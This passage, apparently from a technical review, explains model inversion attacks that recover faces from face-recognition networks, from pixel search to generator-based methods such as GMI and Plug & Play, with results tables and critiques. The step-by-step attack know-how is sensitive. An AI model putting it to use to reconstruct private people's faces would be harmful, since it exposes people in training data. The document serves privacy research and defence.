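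The test also represents a particular kind of attacker, one who already has photographs of the candidates and wants to know which of them a label refers to. Fredrikson and colleagues count the attack as a success if the attacker can identify the victim in a set of photographs that includes the victim. This is a real threat when, for example, a network labels people by number and the attacker has the staff photographs from a company's website. An attacker who has no candidates and wants to learn what a stranger looks like needs a much better picture, and the line-up did not measure whether the attack could produce one.

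In the same paper, Fredrikson and colleagues also attacked decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and made a comparison that would have been useful for faces. Other people had built the trees from survey data and published them online. One survey asked whether people had ever cheated on their partner. The attack identified 21 per cent of those who had admitted it, with no false accusations. When the researchers trained their own trees on half the data, the attack was far more precise for people in that half than for the others, so the trees were revealing something about their own training records. The face experiment had no such comparison. All 40 people were in the training set, and the workers never had to choose between a person's training photographs and new ones. The results therefore do not rule out the objection that a reconstruction is only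 an average of the person's appearance.

### Without the weights

The paper's first picture shows a recovered face next to a training photograph. Its caption describes an attacker who has only a name and access to a system that returns confidence scores, which is accurate for softmax regression. Fredrikson and colleagues replaced the exact gradient with a numerical estimate, which needs only the model's inputs and outputs, and the resulting images looked identical. The search took about a minute instead of 1.4 seconds.

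For the other two networks, they calculated the cost instead of running the attack. Their numerical gradient takes about two queries per pixel. At roughly 70 milliseconds a query, one gradient takes

$$2 \times 10{,}304 \times 0.07 \text{ seconds} \approx 1{,}443 \text{ seconds}$$

or 24 minutes. The perceptron's 3,096 steps then take 52 days and the autoencoder's 4,728 steps take 79, which agrees with the paper's estimate of 50 to 80 days for one face. The perceptron attack would use about 64 million queries and the autoencoder attack about 97 million.

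The time of 70 milliseconds per query cannot apply to softmax regression. Its 5.6 steps need about 115,000 queries, which would take more than two hours at that speed, so each query must have taken about half a millisecond.

The autoencoder figure is also rougher than it looks, because its step count comes from a search over the 1,000 hidden numbers, with decoding and encoding after every step. An attacker without the weights cannot do this and would have to search over pixels instead. Nobody knows how many steps that would take or whether it would produce a face.

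The number of days assumes that the attacker sends one query at a time. The queries for a single gradient do not depend on one another, so an attacker who can send a hundred at once would finish the perceptron attack in about half a day. The number of queries is harder to get around. Most of the commercial prediction services that Fredrikson and colleagues looked at charged by the query, and a company would have good reason to be suspicious of a customer who sent 64 million nearly identical images. The gradient estimate also requires precise confidence values, because rounding can hide the tiny changes on which it is based.

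All of these experiments used networks the researchers had trained themselves. The paper lists several commercial face recognition services that customers could query, but reports no attack on any of them.

### Deblurring a face

The side-information term in MI-Face is intended for a second use, recovering a face that someone has blurred in a photograph to hide the person's identity. The blur is strong enough that the network no longer identifies the person correctly. The attacker runs a series of inversions with the blurred photograph as side information and gets a sharper face. A suitable term would be small when the candidate image, after blurring, matches the photograph. The search would then look for an image that fits both the photograph and one of the people the network was trained to recognise.

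The attack can identify only people in the training set. Fredrikson and colleagues therefore also count it as a success if the hidden person is not in the set and the attacker correctly concludes that the deblurred face matches nobody there. This second condition matters because a search aimed at known people could easily turn a stranger's blurred face into one of theirs. The conference paper leaves the details and results to a companion technical report.

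### What made these faces easy to recover

The AT&T Laboratories Cambridge photographs suited the method very well. A one-layer network's weights are sums of photographs, so the recovered picture is sharp only if the eyes and mouth are in nearly the same place in each one. In these photographs they are, apart from small head movements. Seven snapshots of the same person in profile, from below and at different distances would produce a blurred picture.

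The dark background also helped. A training step changes each weight in proportion to the brightness of its pixel, so the weights for pixels that are nearly black in every photograph barely change. The recovered pattern is therefore concentrated on the head.

With only 40 people, the network could also tell them apart by large, simple features, the kind that remain visible in a faint and noisy image. The attacker knew how to set up the image because every label belonged to a person in a small grey portrait of a fixed size.

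The attack's best result came from a network with no hidden layers. With one hidden layer, it recovered only a faint outline of the face. VGG-Face, which has sixteen layers of weights and distinguishes 2,622 people, is a much harder target.

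## Why the pixel search fails on deep networks

On a deep network, the pixel search can still raise the target's confidence close to 100 per cent, sometimes within a few steps. But the final image usually looks like noise or a jumble of textures, and nobody could use it to pick the target out of a line-up.

### High confidence in unrecognisable images

The first clear evidence came from object recognition. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues repeated Simonyan and colleagues' search on AlexNet, an image classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, but maximised the confidence instead of the logit and left out the penalty on large pixel values. The confidence quickly passed 99.99 per cent, but the images were mostly unrecognisable, so very high confidence is not evidence of a likeness. On 50,000 real photographs, the same network's median confidence was only 60.3 per cent,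 or 86.7 per cent for those it classified correctly.

Nguyen and colleagues called such pictures fooling images. They also produced them without a gradient, by making random changes to images and keeping the ones that scored highest. On a network that reads handwritten digits, this took fewer than 50 rounds to reach 99.99 per cent confidence with images that look like static, so the gradient is not the source of the problem. The team then retrained the digit network to put fooling images in a class of their own, but could still make new ones after 15 rounds of retraining.

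*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) tested the 2015 face attack on a convolutional network, the standard type for images, whose early units each process a small patch of the image. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. None of the ten reconstructions was recognisable. The best, for the truck class, vaguely resembled an average of all the trucks.

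Shokri and colleagues attributed the failure to the variety within each class. In their view, inversion produces an average of the class, which is recognisable when the photographs all show one person but not when they show many different aeroplanes. If that were the whole explanation, inversion would still recover faces from a deep face network. Their test could not show whether it would, because it used a deeper network and more varied classes at the same time.

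Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, gave a different explanation. A deep network assigns each class broad regions of the space of possible images, and the search can end in a part of a region where the images look nothing like the training images. An attacker might then mistake a meaningless picture for private information. Hitaj and colleagues also called convolutional networks notoriously difficult to invert, but their source for this was the paper with the CIFAR-10 test.

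Later experiments favoured Hitaj and colleagues' explanation. *Robust or Private?* (Mejia, Gamble and colleagues, 2019) repeated the CIFAR-10 test on two larger networks and again got images that at best hinted at the class. When one of the two designs was trained differently on the same photographs, the search produced recognisable animals and vehicles. The classes were as varied as before, so variety cannot be the main reason for the failure.

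*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises a broader test that Jenelle Feather and colleagues ran in 2023. They used more than a dozen networks and searched for images that produce the same numbers in a chosen layer as a real photograph does. They then asked people to sort these images into 16 categories. People could recognise some images matched to early layers, but images matched to deep layers looked like noise, and people did little better than guessing. This search had more information than a face attacker has, because its target came from a real photograph.

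### What goes wrong

One cause is the ambiguity that Williams noted in 1986. VGG-Face takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and returns 2,622 logits. Any image therefore has at least 147,906 independent directions in which a small change leaves every logit practically unchanged.

But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the one-layer network in the 2015 attack gave the best faces even though it had about 258 pixels per person, compared with 57 input values per person in VGG-Face. The search worked on that network because the gradient was a combination of training photographs. Hidden layers weaken this link between the gradient and the photographs.

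Probability theory shows what the search is missing. If p(x | c) is the probability of image x among photographs of person c, and p(x) is its probability among photographs in general, then

$$\log p(x \mid c) = \log P_c(x) + \log p(x) + \text{constant}$$

The attacker wants an image that makes the left side large, but the plain search maximises only the first term on the right. A classifier does not output the second term. This was also Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation. They proposed that a classifier learns boundaries between classes, so an image can lie deep inside a class's region and still be far from every photograph.

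The search also exploits patterns that people cannot see. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify it. Such small changes work because their effects add up. If every number in the image moves by ε in the direction that helps, the logit rises by about

$$\varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Suppose the average slope in this sum is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, a change of one brightness level that nobody would notice. With 150,528 numbers, the logit rises by 5.9. If the other logits stay the same, this multiplies the target person's odds by more than 350.

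Mejia and colleagues' results show that a standard network responds readily to such patterns. Starting from plain grey, their search took only 3 steps to produce an image that one network classified as a bird. The bird logit eventually reached 150, compared with an average of 11 for training photographs, but the image still did not look like a bird.

Some fooling images do contain traces of the object. Nguyen and colleagues' starfish image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and their baseball image had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one feature, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. The network apparently responds to local features largely regardless of how they are arranged. A face network with the same weakness could give a high score to an image containing only repeated copies of the target person's left eyebrow.

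Many of these patterns work on only one network. Nguyen and colleagues evolved fooling images for GoogLeNet and tested them on AlexNet, which gave the same label to only 20.7 per cent of them. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) takes advantage of this by switching between several networks during the search. With a suitable switching schedule, images matched to late layers became recognisable, while those from single networks did not. A face attacker would need several networks that can all recognise the target person, but will usually have only one.

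In the fooling experiments, the gradient search reached high confidence without getting stuck at a local optimum, an image that no small change can improve. Almost every starting point had images nearby that the network accepted, so the search never moved far enough to find a natural one. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) shows this with pairs of photographs. The search started from one photograph and altered it to match a network's internal response to the other. On standard networks, the result often still looked more like the first photograph.

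A better starting point does not solve the problem, because the search would move away from even the right photograph. Mejia and colleagues started one search from a real training photograph of a cat and maximised the cat logit. The search drew several extra cats over the picture and destroyed its original shapes.

Finally, a search that maximises confidence can get stuck on a bad image because its gradient fades. At a confidence of 99.99 per cent, the gradient of log P_c is about a ten-thousandth of its initial scale, so whatever pattern raised the confidence that high stays in the image. But avoiding the vanishing gradient is not enough to produce a face. Mejia and colleagues maximised the logit, which does not saturate, for 10,000 steps and still got meaningless images from their standard networks.

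### Hand-made image priors

An attacker can try to replace the missing term, log p(x), with an image prior, usually by adding to the inversion loss a penalty R(x) that is low for natural-looking images. Researchers developed most of these penalties to see what object classifiers had learned, and tested them on objects rather than faces.

**Penalty on pixel size.** Simonyan and colleagues penalised the sum of the squared pixel values. Nguyen and colleagues got the same effect by subtracting the average training image and multiplying what was left by 0.99 after every step. Average confidence fell only to 98.6 per cent, and the images became more recognisable. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, used a steeper penalty,

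$$R(x) = \frac{1}{N B^6} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_i \rVert^6$$

where x_i holds the three colour values of pixel i, measured from the average, N is the number of pixels and B is a typical length for x_i. A pixel at twice the typical length costs 64 times as much as a typical one, so the penalty suppresses glaring colours and hardly affects ordinary ones. But it scores each pixel separately. Shuffling all the pixels of a portrait would leave the penalty unchanged, so it cannot supply any arrangement, let alone that of a face.

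**Blurring.** Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that input gradients are full of fine-grained noise, partly because some layers skip or merge neighbouring positions. Blurring the image after each step suppresses it:

$$x \leftarrow G_\sigma * \left(x - \eta\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right)$$

Here G_σ * replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and σ sets the width of the blur. A hundred blurs one pixel wide equal a single blur ten pixels wide, so a detail survives only if the gradient repeatedly restores it. With stronger blurring, Nguyen and colleagues got clearer pictures of some classes, but many never reached 99 per cent confidence.

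Blurring only the gradient keeps more detail, because each update goes through the filter only once. Baust and colleagues also replaced the usual bell-shaped filter with a more sharply peaked one and got crisper pictures. Some of their images of a king crab included people holding the crab, as in the training photographs. But no such filter can separate an eyelash from noise of the same width or restore detail that the network ignores.

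**Total variation.** This penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. For a grey image, and leaving out constants, Mahendran and Vedaldi's version is

$$R(x) = \sum_{u,v} \left( (x_{v,u+1} - x_{v,u})^2 + (x_{v+1,u} - x_{v,u})^2 \right)^{\beta/2}$$

where v is the row and u the column. With β = 1, going from black to white along a row costs 1 whether it happens in one jump or in ten equal steps. The penalty therefore removes speckle but allows sharp edges. It also left isolated spikes in Mahendran and Vedaldi's images. With β = 2, the single jump still costs 1 but the ten small steps cost only 0.1 in total, so the spikes disappear and the edges blur. The penalty favours flat patches with short boundaries, which suits a cartoon of anything. It contains no information about where the boundary of a jaw or a nostril should be.

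**Random shifts.** Before each step, the attacker moves the image a few pixels in a random direction. Over many steps, this minimises the average loss

$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\left[L(\text{shift}_\tau(x))\right]$$

over all the shifts τ. A pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid loses its advantage. Mahendran and Vedaldi got larger and crisper structures this way, for example in pictures of a tree frog. But a second pair of eyes on the forehead moves with the rest of the image, so shifting does nothing to remove it.

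Mejia and colleagues tried a related method from Google's DeepDream program, which starts with a coarse version of the image and then adds finer detail. It greatly improved the images from their standard networks, but one of the networks tended to produce trucks with too many wheels and deer with too many antlers.

**Batch-normalisation statistics.** Many modern networks rescale the numbers inside each layer using their mean and variance, and store averages of both from training. *Dreaming to Distill* (2019) uses these stored values as a prior. In symbols, the penalty is

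$$R(x) = \sum_l \left( \lVert \mu_l(x) - \hat\mu_l \rVert + \lVert \sigma_l^2(x) - \hat\sigma_l^2 \rVert \right)$$

where μ_l and σ_l² are the means and variances that the candidate images produce in layer l, and the hats mark the stored values. This is the only one of the five priors that comes from the private training data. It suppresses images that produce unusual activity anywhere in the network, including in deep layers that respond to whole parts of objects. However, the stored values are averages over all the people and all the positions in the image. They can help make the picture look like the training set in general, but they cannot supply the features of one person or put them in the right places. They are also missing from VGG-Face, whose older design has no normalisation layers.

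The priors work less well on newer networks. Baust and colleagues used three methods to reconstruct 1,000 photographs from a deep layer's output, then checked whether a different network could still classify them. On VGG19, which has 19 layers, total variation did best, with 44.0 per cent of its reconstructions classified correctly. On DenseNet121, which has 121 layers, its score was 5.9 per cent. The best method on DenseNet121 scored 10.4 per cent and had been the worst on VGG19. The network used to check the reconstructions also changed between the two tests, which may explain some of the gap, but an attacker cannot rely on one prior working on every network.

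*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) argues that networks trained only to discriminate have hidden generative abilities, and uses optimisation to make varied images of many concepts and styles. A network may therefore hold the information needed to make an image even when the plain search fails. But a good picture of a general concept is easier to make than a likeness of one private person, because a slightly wrong nose can make the face look like somebody else.

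### Networks trained to resist adversarial examples

Pixel search works much better on networks that have been through adversarial training, a common defence against adversarial examples. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training photographs. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst small alteration of each photograph:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta, y; w) \right]$$

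Here y is the correct label and δ is the alteration, of size at most ε. Let m be the margin by which the correct class leads, and g the gradient of that margin with respect to the image. To a first approximation, the worst alteration of size ε reduces the margin to m − ε‖g‖. Training therefore discourages patterns that contribute a lot to the gradient but little to the margin on real photographs. The patterns that remain tend to be large and visible, so a search has to produce something like the object to raise the score.

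Mejia and colleagues compared three networks on CIFAR-10. A VGG16 and a wide ResNet, a deep design with shortcuts between layers, had ordinary training. Another wide ResNet had adversarial training, with alterations of up to 10 brightness levels out of 255. The plain search started from grey and maximised the logit. It took 1,136 steps to produce a "bird" on the adversarially trained network, compared with 3 with ordinary training, and the final logit was 44 instead of 150. The adversarially trained network's images were clearer and usually showed a single animal or vehicle.

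For each network, the team also found the training photograph whose output at the last convolutional layer was most similar to the reconstruction's, and measured the distance between the two images in pixel values.

| Network | Accuracy on new photographs | Average distance to the matched training photograph |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary training | 82.2% | 132.5 |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary training | 84.9% | 97.1 |
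| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 78.5% | 82.4 |

The smaller distance is consistent with the clearer pictures, but it is weak evidence that the search recovered particular photographs, because a softer image with less contrast tends to be closer to any photograph than a garish one is. Mejia and colleagues did not compare these distances with distances to photographs outside the training set, and they acknowledge that better measures are needed to distinguish a specific training image from a general trend. They also label this distance "privacy loss" in one graph, although a *smaller* distance is supposed to mean a bigger leak.

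Their images do show what kind of information the search recovers. Ships appeared on water and aeroplanes against blue sky, because most of their training photographs had those backgrounds. Dogs had been photographed in many places, and they appeared against only a contrasting colour. Lettering on trucks came out as blurred lines. This suggests that, on a face network, the search would recover what a person's photographs have in common, including the studio backdrop, and lose what varies between them.

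Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) produced much more impressive pictures in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on ImageNet, the photograph collection used for AlexNet. Sixty steps of plain gradient search at 224 by 224 pixels, with no added prior, then produced varied and realistic images. The network classified only 45 per cent of photographs correctly, so a network does not have to be very accurate to be useful for generating images.

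Santurkar and colleagues' images had an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. This score is higher when a separate classifier labels each image confidently and the images vary as a group. The images did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. They scored 36.0 and BigGAN scored 7.4, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their images are themselves adversarial examples, which can also raise a second classifier's confidence. The same problem can inflate the scores of face attacks.

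Each of their searches also started from a random blurry image whose average colours and layout matched real photographs of the class. A face attacker couldn't make such an image without photographs of the target person, which the attack is trying to recover. Mejia and colleagues ran a fairer test by starting from a grey image, and their search still produced recognisable objects on the small CIFAR-10 images.

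Adversarial training does not guarantee a meaningful picture either. Santurkar and colleagues adversarially trained a network to tell horses from zebras, and it appeared to associate horses with blue sky. Using it to turn a zebra into a horse did not work as expected.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) builds on the 2019 finding and argues that a network's reliance on features people cannot see is what protects its training images. Neither 2019 team attacked an adversarially trained face network. Smith and colleagues did so in 2026, but their search used a face generator, which keeps the image close to a realistic face at every step.

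## Searching through a face generator instead of through pixels

Hand-made priors favour smooth images or ordinary colours, but these properties alone don't make an image look like a face. In 2020, Yuheng Zhang, Ruoxi Jia and colleagues introduced generative model inversion (GMI), which replaces these priors with a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers, called the latent code, into a realistic image. The attacker trains the generator on public photographs of other people, then searches for a code that produces a face the recognition network identifies as the target person with high confidence. Every candidate in the search is a more or less plausible face. Most later attacks by people who have the recognition network's weights use the same approach.

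### How GMI works

The attacker first trains a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns random codes into images, and the discriminator D scores how real each image looks. Training adjusts D to score real, public photographs above generated images, and adjusts G to produce images that D scores higher. These photographs don't need names attached, and the target person doesn't have to appear in any of them.

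Jia and colleagues added a term that rewards the generator when different codes produce images that differ in the target network's internal features. Without it, many codes could produce images with similar features, which would leave little information to guide the search.

The attacker then freezes both networks and changes only the latent code z, to minimise

$$L(z) = -\lambda \log P_c(G(z)) - D(G(z))$$

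The first part is the identity term, which falls as the target network's confidence in person c rises. The second is the prior term, which is high for images that look artificial, and λ sets the balance between the two. D's score is a rough substitute for log p(x), the term missing from the pixel search. Restricting the search to images that G can make turned out to matter more than the prior term, which some later attacks dropped.

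The search can still get stuck, so Jia and colleagues ran it from five random codes and kept the result with the lowest identity term.

### GMI against direct pixel search

The test used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, cropped and reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Jia and colleagues trained three target networks on 30,000 photographs of 1,000 people: VGG16, ResNet-152 and face.evoLVe, a specialised face recogniser. They trained the generator on photographs of the remaining people. A separate classifier, which was 96 per cent accurate on the 1,000 people, then assigned each reconstruction to one of them. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions assigned to the target person.

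They compared GMI with the 2015 pixel search and with a generator that made faces without consulting the target network.

| Target network | Pixel search | Generator alone | GMI | GMI, target among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0% | 0% | 28% | 53% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 44% | 72% |
| face.evoLVe | 0% | 0% | 46% | 76% |

The pixel search produced meaningless patterns, although the target networks classified them as the right people. The generator alone produced realistic faces of the wrong people. A random guess would be right once in 1,000 attempts, so GMI's scores must come from information in the target networks.

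The exact figures are less certain. When Nguyen and colleagues ran GMI's public code for their 2023 paper on the logit objective, it scored 19, 31 and 27 per cent on the same three kinds of network. Attack accuracy is also an imperfect measure of likeness, but the gap between GMI and pixel search is too large for either problem to explain.

The setting favoured the attacker because the public and private photographs came from the same collection, with the same cropping and the same kind of celebrity portrait.

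### What the generator does to the gradient

The clearest account of why this works comes from Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*. Let the image have d numbers and the latent code k numbers. The generator's Jacobian, J, is a table with d rows and k columns. Each column shows how the whole image changes when one number in the code changes slightly. By the chain rule, the gradient for the code is

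$$\nabla_z L = J^{\top} \nabla_x L$$

where ∇_x L is the pixel gradient from the earlier sections. Each entry on the left measures how well the pixel gradient matches one column of J. A pattern at right angles to every column, such as fine speckle, contributes nothing.

When the attacker takes a small step of size η against this gradient, the image changes by about

$$-\eta\, J\, \nabla_z L = -\eta\, J J^{\top} \nabla_x L$$

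The result is always a combination of J's columns, which are the changes the generator can make to the current face, such as a wider jaw or darker eyebrows. This removes any movement away from the set of faces the generator can make.

In the four-pixel example, the gradient of person A's log-confidence at the black image was (1.67, −1.33, −0.67, 1). Suppose a generator has a code of two numbers, where the first sets pixels 1 and 4 and the second sets pixels 2 and 3, so that every image is symmetrical. The columns of J are then (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The code's gradient is (2.67, −2), and the image moves in the direction (2.67, −2, −2, 2.67). Pixels 1 and 4 brighten equally, although the original gradient was larger for pixel 1. The generator has removed the part of the gradient that would have broken the symmetry, (0.33, −0.33, 0.33, −0.33).

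The formula is exact only for very small steps. Larger steps make it less accurate, but the result is still an image the generator can make, because the attacker changes the generator's input rather than the pixels. JJᵀ also scales some directions more than others, so features that are more sensitive to the generator's input change faster. The generator therefore affects both which features the search can change and which it changes first.

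To measure how much of the pixel gradient survives, Peng and colleagues define an alignment score,

$$\text{AS} = \frac{\lVert P\, \nabla_x L \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert}$$

where P keeps the part of the gradient that lies along J's columns, without any stretching. A score of 1 means that the whole gradient points towards images the generator can make, and 0 means that none of it does. The score in the four-pixel example is 0.96.

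Even a random direction scores above zero. On average, its squared length spreads evenly over the d dimensions, and the generator can follow k of them, so the expected score is about

$$\sqrt{k/d}$$

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and a code of 512 numbers, this is √(512/150,528), or about 0.06. In the four-pixel example it is 0.71, so that score is less impressive than it looks.

Peng and colleagues tracked the score during attacks on ordinary face networks, including a ResNet-18 with a 512-number code and a VGG16 with a 100-number code. It stayed only slightly above the random level even as confidence in the target person rose steadily. A score of 0.1 would mean that 99 per cent of the gradient, by squared length, lies in directions the generator cannot produce. A pixel search follows that part of the gradient too, but a generator search discards it, and the small remainder is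 enough to guide the code.

They then proposed that a network leaks more when its gradients align better with the generator. To test this, they retrained a network that could recognise 100 people so that its gradients lined up with natural images. As the alignment score on its training photographs rose from 0.175 to 0.339, attack accuracy rose from 77.9 to 80.8 per cent, although the network had become slightly worse at recognising people. At a score of 0.406, attack accuracy fell to 69.7 per cent. This is weak evidence for the proposal because the rise is small and each figure comes from a single attack.

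Smith and colleagues tested the idea on 48 networks, with and without defences. They measured the fit with a pseudo-R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and near 0 for a useless one. The pseudo-R² was 0.244 on the networks they used to fit the relationship and 0.085 on the others. They point out that the alignment score depends on the path of one particular attack. One defended network's gradient clearly traced the eyes, nose and mouth in their pictures, but the standard attack on it succeeded only about one time in ten. The alignment score helps to explain why a generator improves the search, but it predicts poorly which networks are vulnerable.

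The theory did lead to a better attack. Peng and colleagues averaged the pixel gradient over many slightly cropped, flipped and rotated copies of the current face before passing it back to the code. Patterns that depend on exact pixel positions tend to cancel out, as they do with the random shifts in a pixel search. On one network this raised attack accuracy from 82 to 94 per cent but took about 1.6 times as long. With some older, low-resolution generators, averaging made no consistent difference.

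### Plug & Play Attacks

GMI produced small images and required the attacker to train a generator. In *Plug & Play Attacks*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) instead used StyleGAN2, a public, pretrained generator that makes detailed portraits of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They mainly used a version trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a set of 70,000 photographs. An attacker can use the same generator, unchanged, against any face network.

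StyleGAN2 first converts its random code into an intermediate code. Struppek and colleagues search over this intermediate code because it lets them change one feature with less effect on the others.

The attacker first chooses starting codes by generating many random faces, running them through the target network and keeping the codes whose faces get the highest confidence for the target person. This choice matters because features of the first face often survive to the end. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidently Wrong* that the search always starts from faces of other people. On the undefended network they mapped, only a small region around the target person got high confidence, so rising confidence led the search towards that person. Some defences spread high confidence over many strangers' faces, so the search stops early.

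During optimisation, the attacker crops the generated face slightly differently at each step. The code therefore has to produce a face that the network recognises across many crops, which makes a fooling image less likely. Struppek and colleagues left out a prior term because a discriminator pulls every image towards the public photographs, and the private ones may look different.

The attacker then has to choose among the finished faces, and confidence doesn't help because it is close to 1 for nearly all of them. Struppek and colleagues show three very different faces that all got nearly full confidence for the same person, though none looked like that person. When the faces were randomly cropped, their average confidence fell almost to zero, while that of good reconstructions stayed close to 1. The attacker can therefore keep the faces whose confidence is most stable under cropping, even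 without a photograph of the target person.

Struppek and colleagues removed or changed parts of an attack one at a time. The attack targeted a 101-layer network trained to recognise the 530 actors and actresses in the FaceScrub dataset.

| Version of the attack | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 94% |
| No random crops during the search | 92% |
| No choice of starting codes | 90% |
| No final selection | 80% |
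| Discriminator term added | 79% |
| Cross-entropy as the loss | 76% |

The final selection adds 14 points to the headline figure without changing any image. It discards bad reconstructions, so the figure describes the faces an attacker would keep, and a typical search does worse.

### Keeping the gradient alive

The largest drop in the table comes from using cross-entropy, whose gradient fades as the confidence approaches 1.

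Suppose a network knows 530 people, the target person's logit is 20, and every other logit is either 0.5 or −0.5. The network's confidence in the target is then 99.9999 per cent, and the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit is about one millionth in magnitude.

Struppek and colleagues instead divide all the logits by the sum of their absolute values to get a list u. They compare it with the ideal list v, which has 0.9999 for the target person and 0 for everyone else, using the Poincaré distance,

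$$L = \text{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u - v \rVert^2}{(1 - \lVert u \rVert^2)(1 - \lVert v \rVert^2)}\right)$$

In the example, the target's entry in u is 20/284.5, or 0.07, far from 0.9999. The loss keeps raising the target's logit relative to all the others long after the confidence has levelled off. The terms in the denominator shrink as u and v approach length 1, so the distance grows steeply there and the gradient stays strong.

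Maximising the logit, as Nguyen and colleagues did to improve GMI, is a simpler way to avoid the same problem. *MIBench* (2024), which compared attacks under common conditions, found that the Poincaré loss performed best on its own. Smith and colleagues later got better results than the Poincaré loss with ordinary cross-entropy and a larger step.

A better loss function cannot fix a reconstructed face that only the target network recognises. Nguyen and colleagues checked 1,500 reconstructions with a second network trained to recognise the same people. In 26.7 per cent of cases, the target network recognised the person and the second network did not. They call this overfitting because the search has adapted to quirks of one network's weights.

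An attacker who has only the target network can train substitutes for a second one. Nguyen and colleagues trained several new networks to imitate the target network's outputs on public faces, then searched for a face that the original and the imitators would all identify as the target person. The imitators are trained without photographs of that person, but they learn which strangers the original scores as similar. Because their designs differ from the original's, they are unlikely to share all its quirks. This change alone raised GMI's accuracy on one network from 31 to 61 per cent. In *MIBench*, adding imitators raised the accuracy of the attack using the logit loss from 88.6 to 94.5 per cent, the best result in that comparison.

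### Changing the generator

Other attacks change the generator. KED-MI, which Si Chen and colleagues published in 2021, trains one for each target network. Its discriminator also learns from the labels the target network gives to public photographs, so the generator learns the features the network uses. The attacker then searches for a range of codes for each person instead of a single one. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on one CelebA network, KED-MI reached 81 per cent and GMI reached 31 per cent.

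*Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2023) describes a related attack, PLG-MI. The attacker uses the target network to find the public faces that most resemble each private person, and labels those faces as that person. The attacker then trains a generator on the labelled faces. The generator takes a person's label as an extra input, so the search for each person starts among faces more likely to resemble them.

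The attacker has to train a new specialised generator for each target network, and the generator can pick up that network's quirks along with useful information. Struppek and colleagues suspect that KED-MI tends to produce fooling images when the public photographs differ in style from the private ones.

Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at GAN Priors*, kept a ready-made generator but optimised its intermediate values as well as its input code. A generator builds an image in blocks. The early blocks set the pose and shape of the face, and the later ones add detail. The attacker first optimises the code, then the output of the first block, then that of the second, and so on, limiting how far each output moves from its starting value. This can produce faces that no input code could.

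The extra freedom can also bring back the original problem, because the last block outputs the image itself, and searching there would be a pixel search. In one of Qiu and colleagues' tests, accuracy was highest with three blocks and fell when they included more. Removing the limit on movement lowered accuracy only from 94.7 to 94.5 per cent.

They also compared the main attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub. The table below has one column for generators trained on FFHQ's photographs and another for generators trained on MetFaces, a set of 1,336 faces in artworks from New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art.

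| Attack | Photographs | Art |
|---|---|---|
| GMI | 13% | 4% |
| KED-MI | 13% | 0.3% |
| PLG-MI | 76% | 44% |
| Plug & Play | 96% | 63% |
| Qiu and colleagues' attack | 98% | 95% |

KED-MI's large lead over GMI has disappeared. The private and public photographs no longer come from the same collection, and Qiu and colleagues had to enlarge the older generators to make bigger images. (They also describe their own gain over Plug & Play with the art generator as 15.1 points, when the table's figures differ by 32, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. Their other FaceScrub networks showed gains of 13 to 17 points.)

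In another attack, PPDG-MI, the attacker runs a first round of searching, fine-tunes the generator on the reconstructions, and searches again. Peng and colleagues explain that this narrows the gap between the public faces and the private ones. It should work best when the first round comes close to the private faces, because the generator could otherwise learn to reproduce errors in the reconstructions.

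### What the attacker has to bring

The 2015 attacker needed only the weights and a label. The main additional requirement for using a generator is public images of the same kind as the private ones. This is easy to meet for faces, since StyleGAN2 is free to download. Struppek and colleagues made 200 reconstructions in about five minutes on one graphics processor.

When Jia and colleagues reduced their public set from 1,000 people to 100, accuracy fell by no more than seven points, so the number of public faces may not matter much. But the attacker in this test probably started with part of each face, because the accuracies, mostly above 70 per cent, resemble their results for photographs with part of the face masked. Recovering a face from the label alone may therefore need more data.

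The kind of face in the generator's training data matters more. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the generators on FFHQ instead of on other people from CelebA, KED-MI's accuracy on one network fell from 81 to 53 per cent and GMI's from 31 to 17. The Plug & Play attack's accuracy on a CelebA network fell from 83 to 37 per cent when the generator had been trained on art. Struppek and colleagues found that the attack with the art generator revealed some people's characteristic features but failed completely on others, probably because the artworks contain too little variety. People whose features are rare in the public photographs may be harder to recover for the same reason.

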